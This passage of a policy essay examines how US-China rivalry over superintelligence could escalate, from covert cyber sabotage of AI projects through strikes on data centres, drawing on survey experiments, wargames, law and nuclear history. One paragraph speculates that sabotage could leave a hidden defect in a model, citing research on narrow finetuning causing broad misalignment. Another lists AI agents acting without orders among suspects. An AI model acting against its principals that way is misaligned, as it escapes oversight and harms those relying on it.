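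More surprisingly, the theory claims that the rival may help keep the secret. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The US government knew but said nothing, because public anger might have forced it into a war with the Soviet Union. Carson explains in an E-International Relations interview (*Austin Carson*) that adversaries collude in this way because both fear unwanted escalation. He doesn't claim that this explains all secrecy in war. Governments also hide operations to gain surprise, or because their own voters would object.

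If Carson is right, the firebreak is public acknowledgement of an attack rather than the damage it causes. This firebreak does well on the four-part test. Admitting an attack differs in kind from staying silent, both sides can see whether either has admitted one, the line can be defined briefly, and states have observed the custom of silence since at least the Spanish Civil War.

Outsiders can break the secrecy that allows this restraint, as they did with Stuxnet, which neither Washington nor Tehran chose to reveal. Silence would probably be harder to keep in the AI industry than it was over Korea, because the victim would often be a private company whose engineers, customers and investors want to know what went wrong. American rules generally require listed companies to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, though the Attorney General can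 delay this on national security grounds. A Chinese developer would find it easier to stay quiet.

### Denying what everyone can see

Once an operation is public, the state behind it can still deny it. *Denying the Obvious*, published in *International Organization*, reports three survey experiments on the American public that tested whether denial helps. Respondents read a fictional news story in which a foreign country's ships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. All of them saw evidence of who had done it, then half read that the accused government claimed responsibility and half that it denied any involvement. The researchers combined support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war into a scale from 0 to 100. The effects below come from the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*.

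| Accused state | Evidence in the story | Respondents | Effect of denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | −13.7 points |
| Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | −20.4 points |
| Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | 492 | −3.0 points |

A denial helped a lot when the evidence was moderate and very little when it was overwhelming, though the latter result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Doubt about who was responsible explained more of the effect than worries about America's reputation or feelings of insult. In the first experiment, this doubt accounted for 21% to 46% of the effect, depending on the statistical model.

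The stories were about countries much weaker than the United States, and the effect may be smaller between equals, where fear of war already discourages escalation. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, and officials would have better information. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, in which Russia either claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the two cases.

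Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied people closer to military decisions: 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. It was either an armed attack or a cyberattack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Cadets chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state. The researchers counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force, or if it targeted the state behind the insurgents rather than the insurgents themselves.

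They argue that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but keep it milder, because such attacks sit low on the ladder, where a state still risks fairly little by moving up a rung. Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7% escalated, compared with 5.0% of those who read about an armed attack. The responses to deniable attacks were nonetheless limited. When the attacker was the Iranian army, 27% of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

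The gap between 40.7% and 5.0% is partly due to the scoring. A cadet responding to an armed attack by Iran's army cannot escalate, because nothing on the list is higher. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this and compare the cadets' choices with random ones. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% if they had chosen at random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% at random. The pattern holds, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

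The two studies seem to conflict on whether deniability restrains people, but they measured different things. The tanker experiments compared the same attack with and without a denial, so they are the better test of a denial's effect. The cadet study compared different kinds of attack, and even a mild response could count as escalation. Neither study covers hidden, nonlethal damage to a company's computers, which would presumably provoke less anger.

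About a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack chose to respond with physical force. A coercing state therefore shouldn't assume that a conflict that starts with a cyberattack will stay limited to cyberattacks.

### A threat needs an audience

Secrecy limits escalation by keeping people from knowing what happened. Deterrence, however, requires the opponent to know what will happen if it crosses a line. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) notes that a state can test a missile in public and still use others like it, but if it demonstrates a cyberattack, its rivals can repair the weakness it exploited.

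In 394 games of Tantalus, a wargame used to study threats, 1,090 players each chose an action, heard any threats from the others, and could then change their plans. Threats of cyberattack changed fewer plans than nuclear threats did. Threats meant to deter a planned cyberattack worked about as well as those meant to deter a planned conventional attack, but players made them much less often, apparently because they regarded cyberattacks as inevitable. Real leaders may behave differently, but the game recorded cases in which a threat reversed a decision to attack, which the historical record rarely shows.

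The first result is discouraging for MAIM, which relies heavily on threats of cyber sabotage. The second result somewhat helps the target, which might deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and know that the other knows. It also favours attacks that leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. A state can combine this deterrence with secrecy by announcing a general policy and denying each act. Israel does something similar when it neither confirms nor denies particular assassinations, though its enemies have little doubt that it carries them out.

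Such a policy might discourage a rival from starting a dangerous project. It would be much less likely to make the rival stop one already under way, because a government that suspects sabotage still can't tell which activity provoked the attack or whether giving up that activity would prevent another. Announcing the policy also makes the state's denials less believable, because that state becomes the obvious suspect whenever something breaks.

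Secrecy and deterrence are easier to reconcile if they concern different audiences. An operation can be kept from the public, as Carson's theory requires, while the rival's leaders know about it, which is all that deterrence requires.

| Who knows about the sabotage | Can it deter? | Pressure on the target to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Only the coercing state | No | None |
| The target's leaders too | Yes, if they know what provoked it | Low while they stay silent |
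| The public, though the coercing state denies it | Yes, with some doubt about who did it | Moderate |
| The public, and the coercing state admits it | Yes | High |

The second row offers the best combination. The coercing state could privately tell the rival's leaders what it objects to and hint that it was behind the last failure. Some research supports the idea that covert action can send a message. Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action* summarises Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich's argument that states sometimes draw attention to their covert operations to show resolve while keeping them ambiguous. But a private hint also prompts the target to look for the damage and repair it, and it works only until somebody leaks it.

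Foreign governments may also see a message where nobody intended one. After a private American security company disclosed fast16, the Chinese firm Antiy published *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which treated the disclosure as a display of power. Antiy competes with American security firms and has its own reasons to take this view. Still, a carefully worded hint could meet the same suspicion, or go unnoticed among disclosures that no government planned.

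A state can also make covert action easier to deny by openly promoting other forms of coercion. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) uses formal models to show how this works. If the target government then gets into trouble, observers can attribute it to the open measures. The paper's case is Guatemala in 1954, where the United States publicised embargoes and diplomatic protests while it secretly organised a coup. Export controls could provide similar cover for AI sabotage, because if a Chinese project fell behind, most observers would blame the chip shortage. No public evidence suggests that Washington has used export controls this way, but if Beijing knew this history, it might begin to suspect sabotage behind every new control.

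### What can go wrong

Victims have blamed the wrong party for computer intrusions. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, American officials suspected the Iraqi government of breaking into US military computers. The culprits turned out to be two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker. Some attackers also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack.

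When the evidence doesn't identify an attacker, people may blame a familiar enemy. Among the 245 cadets whose story named no sponsor for the insurgents, 141 still suspected a state. Forty-four chose Iran, 29 chose China and 20 chose Russia. The survey had already asked them about Iran, which may be why they chose it most often. A sabotaged AI developer would have even more suspects, including several governments, commercial competitors, unhappy employees and AI agents acting without orders.

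Officials have mistaken ordinary failures for sabotage too. In 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a water pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The Russian login came from a contractor who had been on holiday there months before the pump failed. At Natanz, managers made the opposite mistake and took sabotage for human error. An AI developer that has heard a general threat of sabotage is presumably more likely to mistake a failure for an attack. This is conjecture, but it is plausible when a large training run breaks down every few hours. The developer's government could then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

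There is strong evidence that sabotage can spread beyond its target. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, though its makers had designed it to do damage only where it found equipment like that at Natanz. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such limit and caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. AI companies use much of the same software and often rent the same data centres, so an attack on one developer could harm others, including some in the attacker's own country.

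Sabotage might also make a model less safe than its developer intended. This is the most speculative of the hazards, and the evidence for it is indirect. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, so a narrow change can have wide effects. But they experimented on a finished model, and their result doesn't show that sabotaging a frontier training run would do the same.

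If covert sabotage left a defect in a model, secrecy would make the danger worse. A developer would probably discard a model that had obviously failed, but it might release one that passed its tests despite a hidden defect, or use it to help build the next model. A state that fears domination might accept that risk to weaken its rival, but one that fears a loss of control would be adding to the danger it wanted to prevent. It would do better to interrupt the project in a way the developer was certain to notice.

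## Open attack: disabling cyberattacks and strikes on data centres

An open attack is one that the attacking state wants the target to notice or cannot hide. At this point, escalation ladders tend to merge the move from hiding an attack to admitting it with the move from cyberattacks to physical force, although states have made each move without the other.

| | The attacker hid it or stayed silent | The attacker admitted it |
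|---|---|---|
| Computer attack | Stuxnet, which outsiders exposed in 2010 | An American attack on a Russian propaganda company in 2018, which Donald Trump confirmed two years later |
| Physical force | Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007, which it acknowledged only in 2018 | Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 |

The Syrian case shows that both sides can avoid escalation by staying silent, even after an air raid. Israel said nothing, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the site, so its president was under little pressure to retaliate. But Syria was hiding a reactor, a reason for silence that the owner of a lawful data centre would not have.

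### Is there a firebreak between computers and bombs?

Scholars disagree about whether the means of attack matters in itself, a debate between effects-based and means-based views (Hoover Institution slides, 2020). On the effects-based view, a cyberattack that stops a data centre for six months is as serious as a bomb that does the same. On the means-based view, governments and publics react less strongly to the cyberattack, and there may be a threshold, or firebreak, between the two.

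Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in 2019 with survey experiments that compared cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks on the United States. Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. This supports the means-based view, but deaths seem to weaken the effect. Kreps and Das (2017) found that support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher when a cyberattack killed Americans than when it caused economic harm.

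Benjamin Jensen and David Banks described another set of experiments in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. They ran war games about a dispute in the South China Sea with more than 100 military officers and students, then adapted them into a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52% of the respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations. Supporters of the firebreak often cite these figures, but the 18% chose to escalate with cyberattacks rather than force, so the survey mainly shows that people were reluctant to start cyberattacks. It provides little evidence of how they would respond to one.

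A later experiment by Jensen and Brandon Valeriano comes closer to that. They presented 400 people, more than half of them students, with a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Half believed that the rival had already used cyber operations, and half did not. Within each half, 100 people could choose cyber responses and 100 could not.

| Had the rival used cyber operations? | Could respondents reply by computer? | Initially wanted to de-escalate | Chose an unusually escalatory set of responses |
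|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 29 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 48 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 30 |
| No | No | 28 | 41 |

Only 20 of the 400 initially wanted to escalate. People who had the option of a cyber response chose milder responses overall, which suggests that they used it instead of something worse. But a state whose AI project has just suffered a cyberattack is in the position of the first two groups. In those groups, the option barely changed how many people wanted to de-escalate, though it did make their responses milder. That result depends on the researchers' judgement of which cyber and conventional responses were equally escalatory.

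The confrontation between the United States and Iran in June 2019 followed a similar pattern. After Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, saying they would have killed about 150 people. The United States reportedly carried out cyberattacks on Iranian military systems instead, and the crisis eased. But three months later the United States blamed Iran for an attack on Saudi oil facilities, so the restraint may not have lasted long.

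*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a longer game to study how cyber weapons affect decisions about nuclear ones. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. Some teams could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some learned that the neighbour could do this to them, some were in both positions, and some were in neither.

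In the first scenario, 40% of the games included cyberattacks on military targets and 30% on civilian ones. Teams mostly kept their armed forces in defensive roles, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario the neighbour invaded, and 85% of the games included air attacks. Many players therefore seem to have thought they could launch cyberattacks while still holding back their weapons, until the enemy used force on a large scale.

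Teams used nuclear weapons in 9% of the games in the second scenario, and every team that did so could disable the enemy's command system. Among teams with this ability, 21% used nuclear weapons when their own command system was not vulnerable, and 11% did when it was. Teams that were vulnerable but lacked the ability tended to become more cautious, although some automated nuclear launches or delegated them to junior commanders. The paper concludes that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's.

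This result is a problem for a coercing state that expects to disable a rival's project with a cyberattack alone, because believing the cyberattack will work may make the state more willing to add a physical strike. However, the game had no live opponent to punish overconfidence, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than any real one is likely to be. The percentages for nuclear use also come from only a few teams.

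*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) compared cyberattacks with a wider range of weapons. The researchers asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that China and Russia were fighting Japan over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Each respondent judged ten pairs of possible strikes, which varied randomly in target country, weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and scale of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This design, called a conjoint experiment, let the researchers separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the death toll.

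The number of deaths mattered most, but the weapon mattered even when deaths and effectiveness were equal. Respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. The gap between cyberattacks and conventional weapons was fairly small. On average, respondents neither approved nor disapproved of either, but somewhat disapproved of nuclear strikes. When they had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one that was less likely to, 76% chose the non-nuclear one.

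The conjoint study therefore suggests that people distinguish only weakly between cyberattacks and conventional bombing, but much more strongly between either of these and nuclear weapons. But its respondents were choosing weapons for their own country to use in an existing war, and they might well judge an attack on their own country differently. They were also all American and came from an online panel that is not fully representative.

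In a real case from May 2019, however, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, after stopping a cyberattack from there. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the bombing shows only that the line between cyberattacks and physical strikes gives little protection once a war is under way.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In quiet times they can relieve pressure by giving leaders an option short of force, but in an acute crisis the same capabilities may push leaders to strike early. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against relying on cyberattacks to calm a crisis, since no two nuclear-armed peers have ever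 used them on each other during one.

The line between cyberattacks and physical strikes does well on two parts of the four-part test. It is visible, because a missile strike is unmistakable, and custom supports it, because states have for decades answered most cyberattacks without force. It does worse on definition and difference in kind. If a cyberattack caused a fire in a data centre and killed the night staff, the survivors would probably see little difference from a missile strike. A more defensible line would separate attacks that physically destroy things or kill people from attacks that do neither, whatever the means. This is close to the line in international law.

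### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A state that suffers a lesser use of force therefore has a legal complaint but no right to respond with force. The United States disagrees, holding that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

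Countermeasures are a milder remedy. They allow a state that has suffered an unlawful act to respond with something that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting a computer system. The response must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply with the law, and not involve force. It should also be reversible where possible.

No treaty says how these rules apply to cyberattacks. Allison and colleagues describe a general consensus that a cyber operation creates a right of self-defence only if it has physical effects. They add that this may be changing, because the updated Tallinn Manual, a non-binding expert study, suggests that severe disruption to infrastructure might be enough.

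Suppose the target is a privately owned data centre that trains AI models and also runs services for hospitals, banks and shops.

| Attack | Probable legal status | What the target state could lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops the work but leaves the equipment intact | Unlawful, but probably not an armed attack | Take countermeasures without force |
| A cyberattack wrecks equipment or kills people | Use of force, and an armed attack if serious enough | Defend itself with force if it was an armed attack |
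| Missiles destroy the building | Armed attack on nearly any reading | Defend itself with necessary and proportionate force |

Private ownership makes little difference, because bombing a building on a state's territory is force against that state. The hospitals and banks matter to the first row because a long outage that endangered patients would strengthen the case for calling it an armed attack. They also matter once a war has begun, because the laws of war prohibit attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. An attacker may target a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers data centres that train and run military AI plausible targets, and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. A data centre with both military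 and civilian customers might qualify, but the attacker would have to count the expected harm to patients as well as to people in the building.

A coercing state would struggle to find a lawful basis for any of these attacks. Building a powerful AI model breaks no rule of international law, so the state could not justify an attack as a countermeasure, which must respond to an unlawful act. A treaty banning such projects would make them unlawful for its members, but would not by itself permit force.

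That leaves anticipatory self-defence, for which the traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, said that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An attack to stop a half-trained model would fall far short of this standard.

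Some governments and lawyers now prefer a looser test, which lets a state act if this is its last opportunity to prevent an attack. A coercing state would surely invoke it, arguing that a completed superintelligence would be unstoppable. However, the looser test still requires evidence that the rival intends to attack. That intent is hard to show if the rival may only want to dominate its neighbours, and impossible to show if the fear is that it will lose control of its AI by accident. A state can sometimes plead necessity when it breaks the law to avert a grave and imminent danger, but most lawyers do not accept this plea as an excuse for invading or bombing another country.

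International law would probably not stop a frightened government, and the United States and China can both veto Security Council action against themselves. The law would have more influence on other governments, which would have to decide whether to help the attacker, stay neutral or impose sanctions. It would also give the target a respectable justification for hitting back.

### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

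The best record of preventive strikes comes from efforts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

| Case | Delay gained | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Blocked one route to a bomb, but may have accelerated another | Diplomatic condemnation and a larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | None |
| China, considered in 1963–64 | None, since Washington did not strike | None |
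| Iran, June 2025 | Months to about two years, on competing American estimates | Missile attacks, then an end to cooperation with inspectors |
| Iran, 2026 | Hard to separate from the effects of a wider war | Attacks across the region, including on commercial data centres |

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate by force. Later research has made the raid look much less successful than it did when it was the standard example of a successful preventive strike. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's weapons effort had been poorly organised before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein gave it serious backing only afterwards. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, reports that the programme grew from about 400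 scientists to 7,000. The new programme worked in secret on enriching uranium and ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

Syria is the clearest success. It had one reactor, probably built with North Korean help, and no known second route to a bomb. It was also soon fighting a civil war, which makes it hard to know whether it would have tried again.

The American debate about China's nuclear programme resembles the AI case more closely, since it concerned a large and hostile state that was expected to become much more dangerous. In 1963 President Kennedy was so alarmed by the programme that he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The following year a State Department study argued that an attack would gain only a few years and that a Chinese bomb would not change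 the balance of power enough to justify the risk. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

American intelligence analysts had also wrongly expected China to use plutonium in its first bomb. It used enriched uranium, so an attack based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong factories. The forecasts of disaster were wrong too. China kept its arsenal fairly small for decades, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years of the test.

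Estimates of how long strikes delay a programme can differ widely, as they did in Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed several leading scientists. Nine days later the United States hit three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Iran then stopped cooperating with them. The strikes may therefore have delayed the programme while making it harder to tell by how much.

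Iran carefully limited its response to the American strikes. It fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving notice, nobody died, and a ceasefire began the next day. Kahn would have recognised this as bargaining by force. But the restraint did not settle the dispute, since the United States and Iran were at war again by the spring of 2026.

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often strikes succeed, because attackers choose targets they expect to be able to destroy. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. There have been fewer conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states, but these attacks don't suggest that nuclear war follows automatically. In 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases and stopped after four days, and Ukrainian drones destroyed strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia, all without anyone using a nuclear weapon. However,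 none of these governments had been told that the attack would cost them their last chance to avoid permanent domination.

### From reactors to data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that data centres would be easier to destroy than a well-protected nuclear plant. It says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would divert money from chips and raise the cost of a leading project to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would also struggle to enlarge an underground site if it later needed ten times as many chips.

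If a strike destroys a data centre, the AI developer may be able to continue the project at other sites. Osirak, by contrast, was a single reactor that Iraq could not replace without a foreign supplier.

The formula for the delay from a chip ban also gives a rough estimate of the delay from destroying data centres. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year and is spread evenly over ten sites. Destroying three of them sets the developer back about six months, and destroying eight sets it back a little over two years. These estimates assume that computing power keeps doubling every year after the attack. Growth could be faster if the government took over other companies' chips for the project, or slower if chips were scarce.

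In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a threat to strike would be credible at all. The attacker might have to destroy hundreds of targets, which he thinks would require nuclear weapons, and it would be relying on uncertain intelligence with no obvious threshold for acting. His conclusion is strongest if the aim is to end a rival's AI programme. Fewer strikes might be enough to interrupt a single training run or an intelligence recursion that needed one very large site.

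A short delay can also matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme. A six-month delay made little difference to whether Iraq would eventually have a bomb. But a coercing state that is six months behind in a race to superintelligence can catch up if it delays its rival by six months. For a state that fears a loss of control, the same delay helps only if somebody uses it to make the technology safer or to negotiate a halt.

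In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that a state at war may attack privately owned data centres, even in countries other than its main enemy.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about preventive strikes on AI projects. The war had already begun, so they did not mark a move from peace to force. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow frontier AI development. It more likely wanted to hurt the United States and its Gulf partners. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that this kind of motive will draw more attention to data centres. American forces were also already fighting Iran, so it is impossible to tell what response the bombing would have provoked by itself.

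The Gulf attacks may nonetheless weaken the norm against striking data centres, because the next government to bomb one can cite them as a precedent.

### Would leaders order a strike?

The usual argument for preventive war starts from the difficulty of enforcing promises between states. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than another. Both would prefer a deal to a war, and the rising state may sincerely promise not to abuse its new strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore decide to fight while it still has a chance. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even when both sides understand each other's strength and intentions.

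Superintelligence looks like an extreme case because the change in power could be enormous, rapid and permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes fears that AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missiles, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Either would remove the nuclear deterrent that now protects the weaker state.

The paper still gives reasons to doubt that states would attack. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But it adds that leaders might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if they could see that a rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

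How much risk is worth taking depends mostly on what leaders believe. Let q be the chance that the rival will achieve domination if left alone, and s the chance that a strike would prevent it. Let L be the loss from being dominated, r the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and N the loss from that war. If nothing else matters, a strike is worthwhile only when qsL exceeds rN. The table shows the value below which r must stay for this to hold, assuming s is 50%.

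| Chance that the rival would dominate | Nuclear war is as bad as domination | Nuclear war is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 40% | 8% |

A leader who doubts that AI will bring domination, and who thinks nuclear war would be far worse, should not strike unless escalation is very unlikely. A leader who is nearly certain of domination, and thinks it as bad as nuclear war, could accept a 40% risk of escalation. Two governments with the same intelligence about a data centre could therefore reach opposite decisions.

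*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a milder version of this disagreement from an exercise at RAND. Participants were asked to advise the US government in a scenario in which the United States and China were both pursuing AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give the first country to get it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that it would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them would also make it less likely that anyone would ask whether the intelligence was right.

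RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In this version, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding the option of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. The model shows that mutual sabotage is a coherent outcome, but this result depends on the chosen payoffs, and real governments might value the outcomes differently.

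The most direct estimate of the danger comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three scenarios in which competition over AGI might lead to a preventive war, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

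As the newsletter Import AI summarises the later RAND version, their judgement rests on four variables:

- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well each kind of preventive action would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

The danger is greatest when leaders expect that whoever gets AGI first will quickly gain explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and keep them for a long time. Many officials in both countries probably do not expect anything so dramatic now, which helps explain the low estimate. The estimate could rise if AI progress convinced them.

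The finding about monopolies is less intuitive because MAIM assumes that the state that is behind will attack, out of fear of what the leader will do. But that state would have to attack a stronger opponent to stop something whose importance nobody has yet demonstrated. A state that already has AGI would know its value and might be able to use it to make an attack cheaper or more effective. It would also know that its advantage would shrink as soon as the rival caught up.

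The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although a few prominent people suggested doing so. American leaders had few bombs at first, expected a long and terrible war, and were reluctant to start one. An AGI monopoly might remove the first two restraints if it provided a decisive military advantage.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the United States and China should each worry about being attacked both before the race ends and after losing it. That gives the trailing state another reason to sabotage the leader early. A promise by the leader not to attack would face the same commitment problem, because the leader could break it once it was strong enough.

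## Whether either side could dominate the ladder

A state that plans or fears a preventive attack will want to know whether it could come out ahead at whatever level of force the contest reached. Kahn called such an advantage escalation dominance. *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy* (Miles, 2018) quotes his definition of it as a capacity, other things being equal, to enjoy "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder".

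The definition concerns a region of the ladder, so a state could dominate economic pressure and still lose a naval war. Later writers often drop this limit. *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful*, for example, requires an advantage at every rung. Derasat, a Bahraini research centre, published it when the phrase was popular among commentators on the 2026 Iran war. The paper also points out that there is no agreed way to measure dominance, so any claim to have it is a judgement.

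Dominance limited to one region of the ladder can push the contest into another. Aaron Miles, who worked on deterrence policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, explains that a state that expects to lose at one level has a reason to move to another where it might do better. If Russia thought the United States would win a conventional war, for example, it would be tempted to use nuclear weapons.

Miles contrasts dominance with flexible response, which aims only to make the opponent doubt that escalating would bring victory. Both rivals can practise flexible response at once, which isn't possible with dominance. A state that seeks dominance over a rival with enough money to compete is likely to start an arms race, so Miles thought the United States could dominate North Korea but not China.

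### Contests in risk-taking

Schelling doubted that superiority would settle a crisis between nuclear powers. If each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can win at the top of the ladder. A move lower down then matters mainly because it raises the risk that both will end up at the top. In *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, Fitzsimmons (2017) summarises the argument: the outcome may depend at least as much on the balance of resolve as on the balance of capabilities.

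The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this view in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that a state with stronger local forces still can't use them safely, because it can't be sure the fighting will stay local. The usual example is West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, which about 12,000 Allied troops held. Soviet forces could have overrun them at any time, but Moscow never tried, presumably because it feared a wider war.

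Resolve can also matter without nuclear parity. Derasat cites Vietnam, where the United States had far more military power but North Vietnam was better able to endure each stage of escalation. Miles accepts that a determined opponent may bet that the stronger side will give up before taking all the losses needed to win.

Fitzsimmons adds that superiority deters only if both sides recognise it. A state that believes it is dominant may also underestimate its opponent's resolve, and the weaker state may take bigger risks if it sees an opportunity that won't last. An AI project on the verge of success would be such an opportunity.

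The evidence from past crises is mixed. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to get their way in a crisis. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed with coercive threats. Nuclear crises have been so rare that reclassifying a few disputed cases can change the result. Kahn himself described escalation as a competition in risk-taking, so he and his critics disagreed mostly about how much capabilities matter.

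### The United States and China, region by region

The table gives a rough judgement for each region of a contest over AI.

| Region | Who seems to have the advantage | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The United States in chips, China in rare earths | Smuggling, substitutes and changes of policy |
| Cyber operations | Unclear | Neither side can show what it could do |
| Conventional strikes on the homeland | The United States | China could answer somewhere else |
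| War around Taiwan | Disputed, though China is much closer | Nobody has fought such a war |
| Nuclear war | Neither | AI might change this |

The American advantage is clearest in chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a November study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Because their estimate for Horinger is uncertain, the true figure could be between roughly 3% and 12%. They searched widely for other Chinese AI sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

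The national gap is a little narrower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one and the American lead in models at six to nine months.

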